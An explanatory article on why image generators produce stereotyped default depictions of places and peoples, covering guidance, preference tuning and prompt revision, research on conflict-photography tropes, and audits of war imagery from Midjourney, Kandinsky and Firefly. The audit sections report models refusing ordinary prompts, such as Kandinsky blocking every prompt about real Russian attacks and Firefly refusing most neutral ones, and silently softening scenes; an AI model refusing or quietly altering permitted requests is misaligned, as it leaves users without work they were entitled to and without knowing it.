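# Stereotyped default depictions of places and peoples in image generation models

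## How an image generator fills in what a prompt leaves out

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. The prompt can be just a few words, and the result can pass for a photograph. *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (OpenAI, 2026) reports more than 3 billion images a week across ChatGPT and the image models OpenAI sells to developers.

That release, from September 2026, is available to every ChatGPT user, paying or not. Google's rival, Nano Banana 2, introduced in February (Raisinghani, 2026, *Nano Banana 2*), became the default that month in the Gemini app, the AI mode of Google Search and the visual search tool Lens, according to Android Central's *Nano Banana 2 is now Google's default image generation model*. Other current systems include ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro, xAI's Grok Imagine and Tencent's Hunyuan Image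 3.0, as well as FLUX.2 and Ideogram 4, which researchers can download and inspect. All six appear in a September 2026 ranking from Arena, a website where people vote between two pictures without knowing which model drew them. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reproduce the ranking in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. It measures which pictures voters prefer, not which models people use.

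The prompt "a street in Lagos" specifies only a city and a street. It leaves open the weather, the time of day, whether the buildings are glass towers or tin-roofed shops, how rich the place looks, whether there are any people, and what they are wearing. A writer can leave these details vague, but an image generator has to fill them in, because the sky must be some colour and the pavement must have people on it or be empty. What a model draws for these open details over many attempts is its default depiction. One picture is little evidence of that default, since any single street in Lagos is a reasonable answer, but a hundred pictures of the same sunny market are good evidence.

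### Learning from captioned pictures

Developers train the model on a huge collection of captioned pictures, so that it learns which pictures go with which words. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists the sources: the public internet, data from partner companies, and material that users and paid trainers supply. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) describes such collections as disproportionately Western, and American in particular. Many of the pictures captioned "Lagos" may therefore come from people who were visiting, reporting or selling stock photographs.

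Captions probably add a bias of their own. Someone who photographs the road outside their office for a colleague doesn't write "Lagos" underneath, because the colleague knows where it is. People tend to name the city when they want to show it, so the name ends up on pictures that fit a common idea of Lagos, while ordinary streets go unlabelled. This is an inference from how people write captions, and outsiders can't check it against a commercial model's training data.

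### Building the picture from noise

Most image models whose workings are public are diffusion models. During training, developers blend a clean picture X₀ with random noise X₁, in proportions that slide from all picture to all noise:

X_t = α(t)·X₀ + σ(t)·X₁, with α² + σ² = 1

The model learns to estimate the direction of the clean picture from the caption and a blend of that picture with noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and takes small steps in the estimated direction. The pictures vary because each starts from different noise. Most of this variety is lost early. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *DiverseGRPO* that the first third of the steps accounts for about 66 percent of the change in diversity.

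Left at that, the pictures match their prompts rather loosely. Developers therefore add a trick known as classifier-free guidance. At each step the model makes two estimates, v(x|c) with the prompt and v(x) without it, and the software combines them:

guided step = γ·v(x|c) + (1 − γ)·v(x)

With γ at 1 this is the plain estimate. Above 1, it exaggerates whatever difference the prompt made.

*Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) gives a useful approximation of guidance, in which pictures are sampled roughly in proportion to p(x)·p(c|x)^γ, where p(x) is how common a picture is overall and p(c|x) is how strongly it suggests the caption. Suppose, using invented numbers, that among all street photographs, plain office streets are 40 times as common as market scenes with Lagos's yellow minibuses. Half of the minibus scenes carry the caption "Lagos", compared with one in a hundred of the office streets.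 Without guidance (γ = 1), the odds are 1 × 0.5 to 40 × 0.01, which gives about 56 markets and 44 office streets in every hundred pictures. With γ = 2, the odds become 0.25 to 0.004, which gives about 98 markets and 2 office streets.

Nearly half of the images labelled Lagos showed an office street, but guidance makes the generator less likely to produce one because that street could be anywhere. Guidance favours images that are recognisable as the place named in the prompt, which are not necessarily the most common ones.

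Real models don't collapse quite like that. Jin, Shi and Gu (2025) note in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* that the guided estimate no longer corresponds to any proper probability distribution, so the approximation is loose. They instead describe the process in stages. Early on, when noise hides all detail, guidance pulls every attempt towards an exaggerated average of all the kinds of picture that fit the prompt, weighted by how common each kind is. The kinds then separate and each attempt settles into one of them. Guidance does not shrink the region that leads to the rarer kind, but few attempts are now close enough to enter it. Late in the process, guidance makes attempts of the same kind more alike, even in small details.

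Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, solved a simplified version of guidance exactly. They found that guidance magnifies the features that distinguish each kind of picture and bunches the output around a single picture, the one the model would draw if its starting noise were zero. They derived a limit on this bunching and observed both effects in large image models. They did not test pictures of places or peoples, but magnifying distinguishing features can fairly be described as caricature.

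Developers accept the loss of variety because stronger guidance gives sharper pictures that match the prompt better. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, two standard measures of variety fall as the guidance weight rises from 3.5 to 7.5 (*Initialization is Half the Battle*, 2026). Users find this loss much harder to notice than a picture that ignores the prompt. It is uncertain how far this applies to ChatGPT, since OpenAI's system cards do not explain how its image models build a picture, though Pfrommer and colleagues point out that other kinds of generator also use guidance.

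### Tuning towards pictures that raters like

After training, developers tune the model to make pictures people prefer. They have people vote for the better of two pictures made from the same prompt, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those votes. Then they adjust the generator until its pictures score well with the reward model. Ban and colleagues trained a reward model on about 5 million Arena votes from April 2025 to June 2026. Tuning FLUX.2 with it, plus some further checks, raised FLUX.2 by 69 points in the Arena ranking.

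The reward model scores one picture at a time, and that is bad for variety. Liu and colleagues put the consequence in an equation. Let w_k be the share of the output that belongs to kind k, r_k the average score of that kind, and r̄ the average score of everything:

dw_k/dt = w_k·(r_k − r̄)

Kinds of image that score above the average take up a growing share of the output, and the rest shrink. Suppose market scenes score 0.6 and office streets 0.5, and each starts with half of the output. The ratio of markets to office streets then grows as e^(0.1t), so markets make up 88 percent of the output after 20 units of training time and more than 99 percent after 50. Even if office streets had started with 90 percent, markets would reach 94 percent after 50 units. This can happen if the average voter, who may never have been to Lagos, finds the market picture slightly livelier, even if no voter believes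 the city is one big market.

In practice, developers don't let this run to the end. They penalise the model for drifting from its untuned version, and Ban and colleagues add lists of yes-or-no questions about whether the picture contains what the prompt asked for. But each of these checks covers a single picture, or compares it with the untuned model's picture for the same prompt. None measures whether fifty pictures for one prompt differ from each other. The yes-or-no questions could even have the same effect as the votes, since a judge who must confirm that a picture shows Lagos needs something in it that identifies the city.

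*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes tuned models converging on one glossy, often overexposed style. In one example, the prompt asked for minimalism, and a reward model gave a high score to an oily, over-rendered picture that a human scored low. Developers also use reward models to filter training data and to choose the best of several finished pictures, according to *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that these models give higher scores to pictures that conform to the dominant demographic features. A bias toward typical depictions can therefore enter the same system during data filtering, tuning and the final choice of picture.

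### Rewriting the prompt and filtering the result

In many commercial systems, a language model rewrites the user's prompt before it reaches the image model, a step known as prompt revision. Users typically can't turn it off, and Urman and colleagues note that developers can see the rewritten text through the programming interface, but it isn't visible on the websites. In an invented example, "A street in Lagos" might become "a bustling street in Lagos at golden hour, with yellow minibuses, vendors under bright umbrellas and women in wax-print dresses". The better the image model follows instructions, the more reliably it will draw these added details for every user whose rewritten prompt includes them. Urman and colleagues compared pictures made from original and rewritten prompts, and identify prompt revision as a cause of stereotyping in its own right.

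Newer systems do more than reword the prompt. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can search the web and reason about the request before generating an image. This might correct a stereotyped default by finding what a particular district looks like, but it might equally return the top search results, which are pictures that somebody already picked as typical.

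OpenAI checks each request against its policies before generating an image and may refuse the request. A monitoring model then inspects the text, any uploaded pictures and the finished image, and blocks anything that breaks the rules. OpenAI also trained the thinking mode to turn risky requests into safe ones. In OpenAI's tests with prompts written to provoke violations, 22.0 percent of the ordinary mode's pictures broke the rules before filtering, compared with 6.7 percent for the thinking mode. OpenAI says the thinking mode did better because it makes risky requests safer.

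When an image generator softens a scene instead of refusing the prompt, the user cannot tell. Someone who asks for a Lagos street after a riot may get a fairly tidy street, with no sign that the system avoided a harsher version. Softening can exclude whole kinds of pictures, even of scenes that are common in life.

### Words for what comes out

Writers on this subject use a few terms loosely, and some of them overlap. A *trope* is a motif that recurs across pictures of different events, such as a lone child in rubble, which can illustrate an earthquake or an air raid. A trope may accurately depict every event it illustrates.

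A *stereotype* is a fixed, generalised belief about a group or place, and a picture is stereotyped when it reduces its subject to such a belief. *ViSAGe* (Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024) records stereotypes as pairs of an identity and an attribute, such as Mexican and sombrero. It keeps only the 385 of 1,994 attributes that a picture can plainly show, since one like "intelligent" is hard to draw.

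*Flattening* means using the same few cultural markers for a place whatever the subject of the picture, such as putting palm trees behind a Lagos dentist, a Lagos tax office and a Lagos chess tournament. Urman and colleagues treat flattening as necessary but not sufficient for stereotyping. The palm trees give a narrow view of the city but imply little about its people. If the pictures showed heaps of rubbish instead, they would be both flattened and stereotyped.

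*Homogenisation* means drawing the members of a group as more alike than they are, such as forty Nigerian lawyers with the same face and build. *Exoticism* means showing people in traditional or unfamiliar dress and settings even where these don't suit the activity, such as a surgeon operating in ceremonial robes. Both ideas are older than image generators. The literary scholar Edward Said made them central to his account of how Western writers described the East.

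*Markedness*, a term from linguistics, is the unequal treatment by which one group counts as the unstated norm and others carry a signal that they differ from it. If a user asks for "a living room", the model draws some country's living room without identifying the country. If the user asks for "a living room in Italy", the model adds things to make the room look Italian. Users presumably want that, so markedness is not a fault in itself. The country for which the model adds the least is the one closest to its unstated norm.

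### Three different complaints

People may object to a default depiction for different reasons. The model may draw some kinds of street much more or less often than they occur. Its range may be too narrow, so that a hundred attempts give only a handful of scenes. Or its pictures may demean the people in them, whatever the proportions. These problems can occur separately, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that 40 percent of the streets in Lagos are residential, 30 percent are markets, 20 percent are business streets and 10 percent run through waterfront settlements, and that three models each draw a hundred pictures.

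| | Residential / market / business / waterfront | Clearly different scenes | Demeaning pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 / 30 / 20 / 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Model B | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 85 | 0 |
| Model C | 40 / 30 / 20 / 10 | 85 | 30 |

Model A gets the mix exactly right but repeats the same four scenes. Model B's scenes are varied, but it draws waterfront settlements two and a half times as often as it should. Model C has an acceptable mix and range, but the people look filthy or menacing in thirty of its pictures.

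The evidence needed also differs. Judging the mix requires a reference, which exists for some subjects. Abdel Magid and colleagues, for example, could compare scores for pictures of different jobs with official US figures on how many women hold them. No agency publishes the share of Lagos streets that have a market, and it isn't obvious whether to count by street, by length or by the number of people walking there. Even with a perfect reference, an editor choosing four pictures for a schoolbook might prefer model B.

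Measuring how varied a model's pictures of Lagos are requires only a rule for when two pictures count as different, not facts about the city. Liu and colleagues use software that imitates human judgements of similarity. People have to judge whether a picture is demeaning. Jha and colleagues rate how offensive an attribute is separately from how often it appears, reasoning that depicting a group as poor can offend more than depicting it as rich.

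Fixing one fault can cause another. Forcing model A to spread its output evenly over the four kinds of street would give it the same wrong mix as model B. If model C's thirty offending pictures are also its only market scenes, deleting them would remove markets from its pictures of Lagos.

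## What research on conflict photography says about recurring images

For decades before anyone trained a model on captioned pictures, photographers, newspapers and charities repeated many of the stock scenes that image generators now draw. Scholars have tried since the 1970s to explain why, some by reading a few famous photographs closely and others by counting how often scenes recur.

### Why the same pictures come back

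One explanation for recurring images is that photographers copy earlier depictions. Edward Said similarly argued in *Orientalism* (1978) that European scholars, novelists and officials built up a fixed stock of figures and scenes for the East, and that each new writer drew on this stock more than on the countries. Travellers looked for what they had read about, then wrote about it in their own books. *Awards, archives, and affects* (Zarzycka and Kleppe, 2013) cites Said in discussing the 2011 winner of World Press Photo, one of the largest annual contests for news photographs. The picture, by Samuel Aranda, shows a veiled woman in Yemen holding her injured son, in a style close to nineteenth-century Orientalist painting.

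The American essayist Susan Sontag looked to attention and memory to explain why people copy some pictures and forget others. In *Memory as a Freeze-Frame* (2004), she argued that people remember a war as a handful of still pictures, and that photographers compete to take ones that shock. The most shocking appear so often that they become clichés.

Susan Sontag argued that most wars never take on a wider meaning for outsiders. The Chaco War of 1932–35 between Bolivia and Paraguay killed a hundred thousand soldiers, and the German photojournalist Willi Ruge took superb close-ups of the fighting, but hardly anyone remembers the war or the pictures. Robert Capa's photograph of a falling soldier in the Spanish Civil War, which began in 1936, is still famous. Outsiders saw the war in Spain as a rehearsal for a European war, but regarded the Chaco War as a matter between Bolivia and Paraguay. If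 Sontag is right, the war pictures people remember come from the few wars that outsiders thought stood for something larger.

Susan Moeller, who taught journalism at Brandeis University, argued in her book *Compassion Fatigue* that formulaic news coverage makes audiences tire of distant misery. Kirkus Reviews noted in 1998 that this reverses the usual account, in which audiences tire first and editors respond with thin, formulaic coverage. The Belfer Center's *Compassion Fatigue*, a summary of one of her talks, attributes the formula to the pursuit of profit.

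Moeller, in *A Hierarchy of Innocence*, explained why the formula so often features a child. During the Cold War, Americans thought they knew which side was good in a foreign conflict. Once they no longer did, journalists and politicians looked for victims whose innocence nobody would dispute, and only children qualified. Readers can sympathize with a starving child without knowing who is fighting whom, and such coverage usually tells them little about the conflict.

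Not everyone accepted Moeller's claim that repeated images wear out compassion. *Media Starvation Diet*, a review in The Nation, suggested that her evidence fitted another explanation, that pictures fail because they come without a story. According to the review essay *Representing Contemporary War* (2003), Sontag had once made the same claim about repetition but later came to doubt it. Only experiments on viewers can settle the question. Moeller's explanation of the formula doesn't depend on the answer, since editors may use a formula that has no effect on anyone.

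*About to Die* (2010), by the communication scholar Barbie Zelizer, explains why news pictures often show people on the point of death. An editor who won't print a picture of a corpse can print one taken just before the death, and readers infer what followed. In The World (2013), Zelizer applied the idea to famine in Somalia. The child in the picture is unnamed and stands for the whole famine, and the viewer cannot tell whether the child is still alive. Zelizer also said that such pictures tend to appear when the situation is already desperate. Photographs from the earlier months, when food was only getting expensive, would look different, but newspapers have little use for them.

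The media scholar Lilie Chouliaraki focuses on the viewer, who is safe and usually far away. Chouliaraki and Tijana Stolic sorted 2015 news from five European countries by whether it presented refugees as bodies in need, people to feel for, a threat, guests to welcome, or an occasion for viewers to reflect on themselves. Each presentation gives the viewer a familiar role, which may be why the motifs last. Zarzycka and Kleppe, citing Chouliaraki among others, warn that when the viewer and the person pictured are so unequal, compassion can become an emotional outlet that leads to no action.

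### From the event to the page

Governments can limit which pictures editors have to choose from by keeping photographers away. In 2001 the Australian government refused to let the Norwegian ship Tampa land asylum seekers it had rescued at sea, and it then tightened its control over photographs. The VII Foundation's *When Governments Reveal the Power of Images* describes the rules, drawing on a study by the political scientist Roland Bleiker and three colleagues. Officials had orders not to "humanize" asylum seekers, and the navy kept photographers at a distance. From 2011, journalists who visited detention centres had to submit their pictures to officials, who could pixelate or delete them. The stated reason was to protect people whose families might suffer reprisals at home, a real concern that refugee organisations share, but the restrictions still led to a decade of pictures of boats.

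One exception shows how much depended on access. Barat Ali Batoor, a Hazara refugee, photographed his fellow passengers on a boat heading from Indonesia towards Australia. The picture won a national award in 2014, and the judges said it was the first time they had seen what such a boat looked like, according to The Conversation's *Worth a thousand words*.

News space is also limited. Nieman Reports' *Educating Journalists* notes that a tragedy in Rwanda has to compete with news of a cloned sheep, so a war may get only one photograph that day. Editors often find that photograph in a picture archive. Zarzycka and Kleppe point out that "mourning woman" is a basic search category in the archives of Getty and Reuters. An editor with half an hour to illustrate violence in a country will probably choose a picture that fits any violence there. Aranda's photograph first ran in the *New York Times*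 beside an article about American drone strikes in Yemen, although Yemeni government forces had injured the young man.

Photographers then learn from prizes which pictures the profession admires. World Press Photo's touring exhibition draws more than 3 million visitors in 45 countries. Zarzycka and Kleppe sat in on the judging for three years and heard comments such as "This image chills me to the bone". Judges chose the Photo of the Year with a worldwide public in mind, and one remarked that the picture would hang on walls as a poster. In choosing the 2011 winner, the jury passed over pictures of furious crowds and toppling statues for a gentler one by Aranda, which it praised because it could stand for Egypt, Libya or Syria as well as Yemen. Fourteen of the eighteen judges came from the United States, Britain or elsewhere in Western Europe.

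World Press Photo itself has since acknowledged, in *Photographs Are Not Passive Reflections of Reality*, that certain tropes have dominated its winning photos and that most of the winning photographers were men.

### Charities, tourists and the picture of Africa

Aid organisations also have a reason to repeat a motif, because a charity's picture has to show both a need and a remedy, ideally including what the donor's money does. *The elephant in the room* (Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues, 2024) traces the resulting image, a suffering African child beside the organisation's relief or its volunteer, back to colonial times. Critics call this the "white saviour" picture. It became so common that a blog, *Humanitarians of Tinder*, collected screenshots of people who used such photographs of themselves in their dating profiles.

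Another reason a single child suits fundraising is that people tend to help one known sufferer more readily than a crowd, which psychologists call the "identifiable victim effect". Zarzycka and Kleppe touch on this. A mother with a child works in much the same way. In the University of Glasgow's *How the media's double standard is failing refugees*, Bleiker calls the pair one of the world's most recognisable humanitarian symbols.

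Tourism promotes the opposite picture of Africa. Alenichev and colleagues describe a vast savannah where people and animals live in harmony, an image that films helped to spread. They cite an analysis of 50 films made over a hundred years, which found three versions of Africa: a wilderness without cities, an exotic colonial town of street markets, and a modern city of poverty and violence. In 2014 Delta Airlines used a giraffe to represent Ghana, where giraffes do not live.

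Some of these scenes exist because people in some pastoral communities act out an "unspoiled" way of life for paying tourists. Even an honest photograph of that performance adds to the stereotype. Such pictures are also very easy to find. Using a search engine, Alenichev and colleagues took less than a minute to reach a volunteering website that offered Kenyan villages and elephants. Anyone who collects captioned pictures of Africa from the internet will get many of these.

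### What the counts show

Critics of photography may overestimate how common its clichés are. One writer interviewed by History News Network complained that Sontag and many others approach photographs with suspicion and even dislike, whereas the great film critics loved films. Someone who dislikes war photographs will notice repeated images, such as weeping mothers, and may overlook the pictures in between.

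Zarzycka and Kleppe examined the 322 pictures of war, disaster or conflict among 623 prizewinners in six World Press Photo categories. They called a picture a trope if a human body carries its meaning, viewers recognise the motif from earlier art or journalism, it stirs strong feeling, and it can stand for something general such as the horrors of war. They classed 120 of the 322 pictures, or 37 percent, as tropes.

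| Year | Pictures of war, disaster or conflict | Tropes | Most frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 73 | 4 (5%) | none more than once |
| 2010 | 114 | 50 (44%) | dead man (14), survivor among ruins (9) |
| 2011 | 135 | 66 (49%) | battlefield (14), male protester (12) |

Seven of the 10 pictures entered singly were tropes, compared with 113 of the 312 that belonged to a longer photo story. The sample of single pictures is small, but the difference makes sense, because a single picture has to sum up an event, while a series has room for ordinary moments, such as somebody making tea. The roles also divided by sex. Soldiers and protesters in action were men in 22 pictures and a woman in one. Mourners and people being rescued were women in nine and men in two.

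Motifs may recur because events do. Every war leaves corpses and ruins, and a photographer who avoided them would be hiding something. The table partly supports this explanation. Twelve of the thirteen male protesters come from 2011, the year of the Arab uprisings, and the 2010 pictures of ruins come from a year that began with the Haitian earthquake. Men do most of the fighting, so 23 dead men to one dead woman may be roughly what photographers saw. The rescue pictures, which show six women and one man, are harder to explain this way, but the sample is small. If rescuers pulled out men and women equally often, a group of seven would include six or more women about one time in sixteen. The pictures also aren't independent. A prize-winning story can include twelve of them, so one photographer at one demonstration could account for most of the protesters.

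There was no shortage of war in 2009, yet only four of 73 pictures were tropes, so war does not produce them automatically. But the share of tropes went from 5 percent to 44 percent in a year, so the contest is hardly a fixed system either. Ayperi Karabuda Ecer, who chaired the 2009 jury, said that many entries looked alike and that the jury had wanted to open doors. Zarzycka and Kleppe offer no firm explanation. They coded every picture themselves and settled disagreements by discussion, and they admit that their sense of what is recognisable is that of educated Westerners.

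The count also lacks a comparison with the losing entries. Photographers submitted 101,254 pictures to the 2011 contest, and nobody knows how many of the losers were tropes. If half of them were, the jury didn't favor tropes but received a lot of them. Prize winners also don't represent all press photography. World Press Photo had a category for happy and humorous news until 1989, and newspapers print many pictures of ordinary events such as council meetings.

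Bleiker and colleagues avoided the prize problem by studying the front pages of *The Australian* and the *Sydney Morning Herald* during two periods of argument over asylum seekers. According to The Conversation, they found that 42 percent of the pictures showed large groups and only 2 percent showed individuals with recognisable features. People did arrive by boat in groups, which can explain the first figure but not the second, because a group can be photographed closely enough to show faces. Few faces were recognisable because the pictures were taken from a distance, and the government had arranged much of that distance.

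*Unmasking Deviance*, a study of English national newspapers, found that their pictures made asylum seekers look deviant and dangerous. By contrast, CNN International's photographs created an emotional connection with refugees, according to research summarised in Arithmetic of Compassion's *The Effects of Dehumanizing Visual Portrayals of Refugees*.

The best way to test whether events dictate the pictures is to compare how several outlets cover the same event. El Damanhoury, Lokmanoglu and colleagues (2026), in *International media coverage of the 2023 Gaza War*, examined photographs of death and impending death in almost 2,000 articles. Four of the outlets were Western (Voice of America, the BBC, France 24 and Deutsche Welle), and the others were Al Jazeera English, Turkey's TRT and China's CGTN. The non-Western outlets showed the dead of Gaza in full and graphic detail. The Western outlets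 mostly did not, and they gave more weight to Israel's account of its fight against Hamas. All seven were covering the same war in the same months, so editors' choices must account for much of the difference.

This finding fits Zelizer, who would expect squeamish editors to prefer the moment before death. It fits less well with Sontag's point, as reported in a Light Research review, that the press shows the dead of remote places more openly than its own, because Western outlets held back from showing the dead in Gaza. The finding and Sontag's point could still both be right, since the study did not compare Palestinian dead with American dead.

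In *How does war look like on the European mainstream media Facebook*, Dumitrescu (2026) used AI to classify pictures and compared how 51 large European media organisations covered the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, drawing on more than 90,000 Facebook posts from spring 2024. The wars received unequal amounts of coverage and each had its own visual devices, but the portrayals also had much in common, and both kept the viewer at a distance from the people affected. Only part of the recurring imagery is therefore specific to one war.

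### Eight features for scoring a picture

Zarzycka and Kleppe's test is hard for others to repeat because three of its four conditions depend on the viewer. *Regarding the Pain of Others* (Sontag, 2004) opens by recalling Virginia Woolf's proposal to a male lawyer in the 1930s that they look at the same photographs from Spain and see whether they felt the same things. Two coders may likewise respond differently to the same photograph, and will agree much more often on how many people are in the frame than on their responses to it.

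A codebook is a list of questions with fixed answers, which lets different people score the same pictures and compare results. The eight questions below cover most of what the scholars describe, and they work on any picture, whether a person or a model made it. The last column gives the scores for Aranda's photograph from Yemen.

| Feature | What the coder records | Aranda, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | None, 1, 2–5, 6–15, more than 15 | 2 |
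| Visible faces | How many people a stranger could recognise | 0 of 2: a niqab covers hers, and he turns his away |
| Who acts, who receives | For each person: acting, receiving or neither | She holds him, he receives care |
| Gendered roles | Apparent sex of those who act and receive; "unclear" is allowed | Woman comforts, man suffers |
| Perpetrators | Visible, hinted at (a weapon, a uniform), absent, or none exists | Absent |
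| Viewpoint | Close, middle, far or aerial; looking up, level or down | Close enough to show pen marks on his arm |
| Setting and period | Kind of place; any object that dates the picture | Bare wood; nothing identifies the mosque or the year |
| Ordinary life | Anything unrelated to the crisis | A handbag on her arm, flowers on her gloves |

The scores show why the jury could treat the picture as universal. Nothing in the frame identifies the demonstration, the government or the tear gas, so viewers need the caption for those details. Fatima al-Qaws, the woman in the picture, had gone out twice to look for her eighteen-year-old son Zayed, and found him among the wounded in a mosque that served as a field hospital. She also took part in the resistance, and said the award made her proud to be a woman, a mother and a Yemeni. A coder who correctly marks her as a woman comforting a man learns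 little of this.

Ron Haviv's photograph from Bijeljina in Bosnia, taken in April 1992, scores almost the opposite way. It shows several Serb soldiers, one of whom is about to kick a woman lying face down on the pavement between two other bodies. He is seen from behind, with sunglasses on his head and a cigarette in his hand. Showing the perpetrator makes a picture more specific, but it doesn't explain the war. John Kifner of the *New York Times* wrote that the picture tells you everything you need to know. Sontag disagreed, pointing out that a viewer couldn't even learn from it that the woman was Muslim.

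A single score does not show that a picture is faulty, since most people who suffer in wars are nowhere near the person who caused it, and a close-up has to leave things out. Patterns appear over many pictures, when the coder calculates the share that has the most common answer for each feature. If perpetrators are absent from 95 of 100 pictures of a war in one collection and from 60 of 100 in another, the first collection has the narrower range on that feature, whatever the true proportion on the ground. As with the Lagos streets, judging whether it is also wrong requires a reference, which could be everything the news agencies sent out that month.

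Lopsided features also make agreement between coders look better than it is. Suppose two coders each mark perpetrators as absent in 90 pictures out of 100, and give the same answer on 90. By luck alone they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

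Agreement of 90 percent is mediocre here, although it sounds excellent. The coders disagreed only about the few pictures that may show a perpetrator, such as one with a soldier at the edge of the frame who might be a guard or a rescuer. Coders should practise on those pictures before they score any others.

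## What models draw when asked for war, hunger and aid

Researchers also use codebooks to audit image generators. They send a model a long list of prompts and code the images it returns. The results depend heavily on how they word the prompts and which ones the model refuses to draw.

### Forty-one Ukrainian cities

In March 2024, Makhortykh and Bareikytė (2025, *Generic visuality of war?*) audited Midjourney, an American image generator, and Kandinsky, which was made by Sber, a bank majority-owned by the Russian state. They chose 41 Ukrainian cities and towns in four groups: destroyed and occupied by the Russian army, occupied but mostly undamaged, damaged but not occupied, and little affected. For each place they asked for a picture of it under attack, occupied or liberated, by either Russia or NATO. This produced 246 prompts, such as "Generate a professional photo of the city of Avdiivka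 under attack by Russia".

NATO hasn't attacked, occupied or liberated any Ukrainian city. The researchers included NATO because such claims are part of Kremlin disinformation, and they wanted to see whether the models would illustrate them. They had planned to name Ukraine as a third party, but Kandinsky rejected every prompt containing that word. The audit therefore has no pictures of a city liberated by Ukraine, as Kherson was in November 2022.

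Midjourney produced an image for every prompt, including one about a NATO attack on Kyiv. Kandinsky blocked 49 percent of the prompts. It blocked all 41 about Russian attacks, including real ones, which made up about a third of its refusals, but it drew some fictional attacks by NATO. Still, the blocking doesn't follow the Kremlin's line very closely. Kandinsky also blocked some prompts about cities "liberated" by Russia, Moscow's own term, and drew some about cities "occupied" by Russia, a claim that can break Russian law. A crude filter on sensitive words might produce this pattern.

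The images the models did produce mostly showed ruins. Wrecked buildings and streets made up more than 70 percent of the elements researchers coded in Kandinsky's output, followed by religious symbols, usually Orthodox churches. In Midjourney's output, combat came second and living people third. Both models drew few people, and neither showed the dead or wounded, apart from a few bodies in Kandinsky's images of Russian occupation. Kandinsky also drew very little combat, partly because of its refusals, since combat appeared mainly in response to prompts about attacks.

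Both models usually showed the city from above, as in a drone photo. Kandinsky did so almost every time, whereas more than 30 percent of Midjourney's pictures were at street level. Kandinsky's pictures were mostly grey and overcast, while Midjourney's tended to be sunny and richly coloured. Midjourney also sometimes put snow-capped mountains behind cities in southern Ukraine, where there are none.

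Russian forces destroyed much of Mariupol in 2022. When the prompt described the city as "occupied by Russia", Midjourney drew it intact and rather beautiful, with Orthodox churches. It did the same for Popasna, another destroyed town. Such pictures would suit the occupiers because they leave out the destruction. Makhortykh and Bareikytė suggest that the model was repeating a stereotype of Russia as an Orthodox country. The word "occupied" may also matter, because it doesn't imply a particular scene in the way that "under attack" implies smoke and rubble. The model may therefore have relied on pictures of Mariupol from before the siege.

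The wording also makes it hard to interpret the scarcity of people. A "professional photo of the city" normally shows the skyline from high up, with hardly anyone recognisable in it, even in peacetime. The audit did not include the same prompts without the war, such as "a professional photo of the city of Avdiivka", which would be needed to isolate the war's effect.

### The same war with people in it

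Another audit of the same war used differently worded prompts, and its images showed plenty of people. Laba, Roman and Parmelee (2025), in *Memory of the multitude and representation in AI-generated images of war*, made 200 pictures on one day in August 2024, using Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and the open model Stable Diffusion. Seven of their 23 prompts were neutral, such as "Depict a scene from the Russia-Ukraine war". Seven took a Russian point of view, seven took a Ukrainian one, and two asked for invented products such as a film poster.

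People appeared in 156 of the 200 pictures, and 103 of those showed soldiers. Most of the soldiers were good-looking adult men standing still with stoic expressions. Both audits tested Midjourney, five months apart, and the company may have changed the model in between. But asking for a "scene" instead of a "city" probably explains much of the difference.

The three systems also differed in which prompts they refused. Stable Diffusion refused none. Midjourney refused most requests for pictures of Putin or Zelensky in the war, though it drew Zelensky when the prompt was written from a Ukrainian's point of view. Firefly refused more than half of the prompts, including all but one of the neutral ones. Its images often showed people in peaceful countryside with no sign of war.

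Prompts from a Russian viewpoint produced images with less destruction than prompts from a Ukrainian one. National symbols matched the viewpoint less reliably. Of the 28 pictures from Russian-viewpoint prompts, four contained a Ukrainian flag and only two a Russian one. For the film poster and a book cover, Midjourney drew soldiers in uniforms resembling nineteenth-century Tsarist ones, with epaulettes and sashes.

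Laba and colleagues call the result sanitised, because the pictures leave out death, injury and suffering children. They contrast it with press photographs of other conflicts, citing a study in which 23 to 30 percent of British newspaper pictures of the 2006 war in Lebanon were graphic, a category that included mourning and covered bodies. They also cite a closer comparison, a study by Young and Omosun of how four news outlets pictured the war in Ukraine.

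| Pictures of the war in Ukraine | Ruins as setting | Injured Ukrainian civilians |
|---|---|---|
| *The Guardian* | 42% | none |
| *New York Times* | 33% | under 3% |
| A Ukrainian news outlet | 14% | under 3% |
| A Russian news outlet | 2% | none |
| 200 generated pictures | 35.5% | none or almost none |

If the generators had shown injured civilians as often as the *New York Times* did, fewer than six of the 200 pictures would have included one. Finding hardly any is therefore weak evidence that the models sanitise the war more than newspapers do. Both the pictures and much of the newspaper coverage were sanitised compared with the war itself.

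The generated images also show ruins about as often as the two Western newspapers did, and at a very different rate from the Ukrainian outlet, which ran more pictures of politicians. This is consistent with the models having learned about this war largely from Western news. The comparison is rough because the two teams defined ruins differently and the 35.5 percent is an average of three systems that behaved very differently.

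### Gaza from 28 captions

In *Visualizing conflict*, Theodosiou, Papa and Markou (2026) chose 28 news photographs of the war between Israel and Hamas, published by the *Guardian* and Al Jazeera between October 2023 and January 2024. They gave each photograph's caption once to DALL-E, which was then the image model in ChatGPT, and once to a tool called DeepAI. They mixed the 56 generated images with the original photographs and showed them to 178 Cypriot journalism students, who rated them for realism, aesthetics and impact. The researchers then analysed the ten highest-rated images from each tool.

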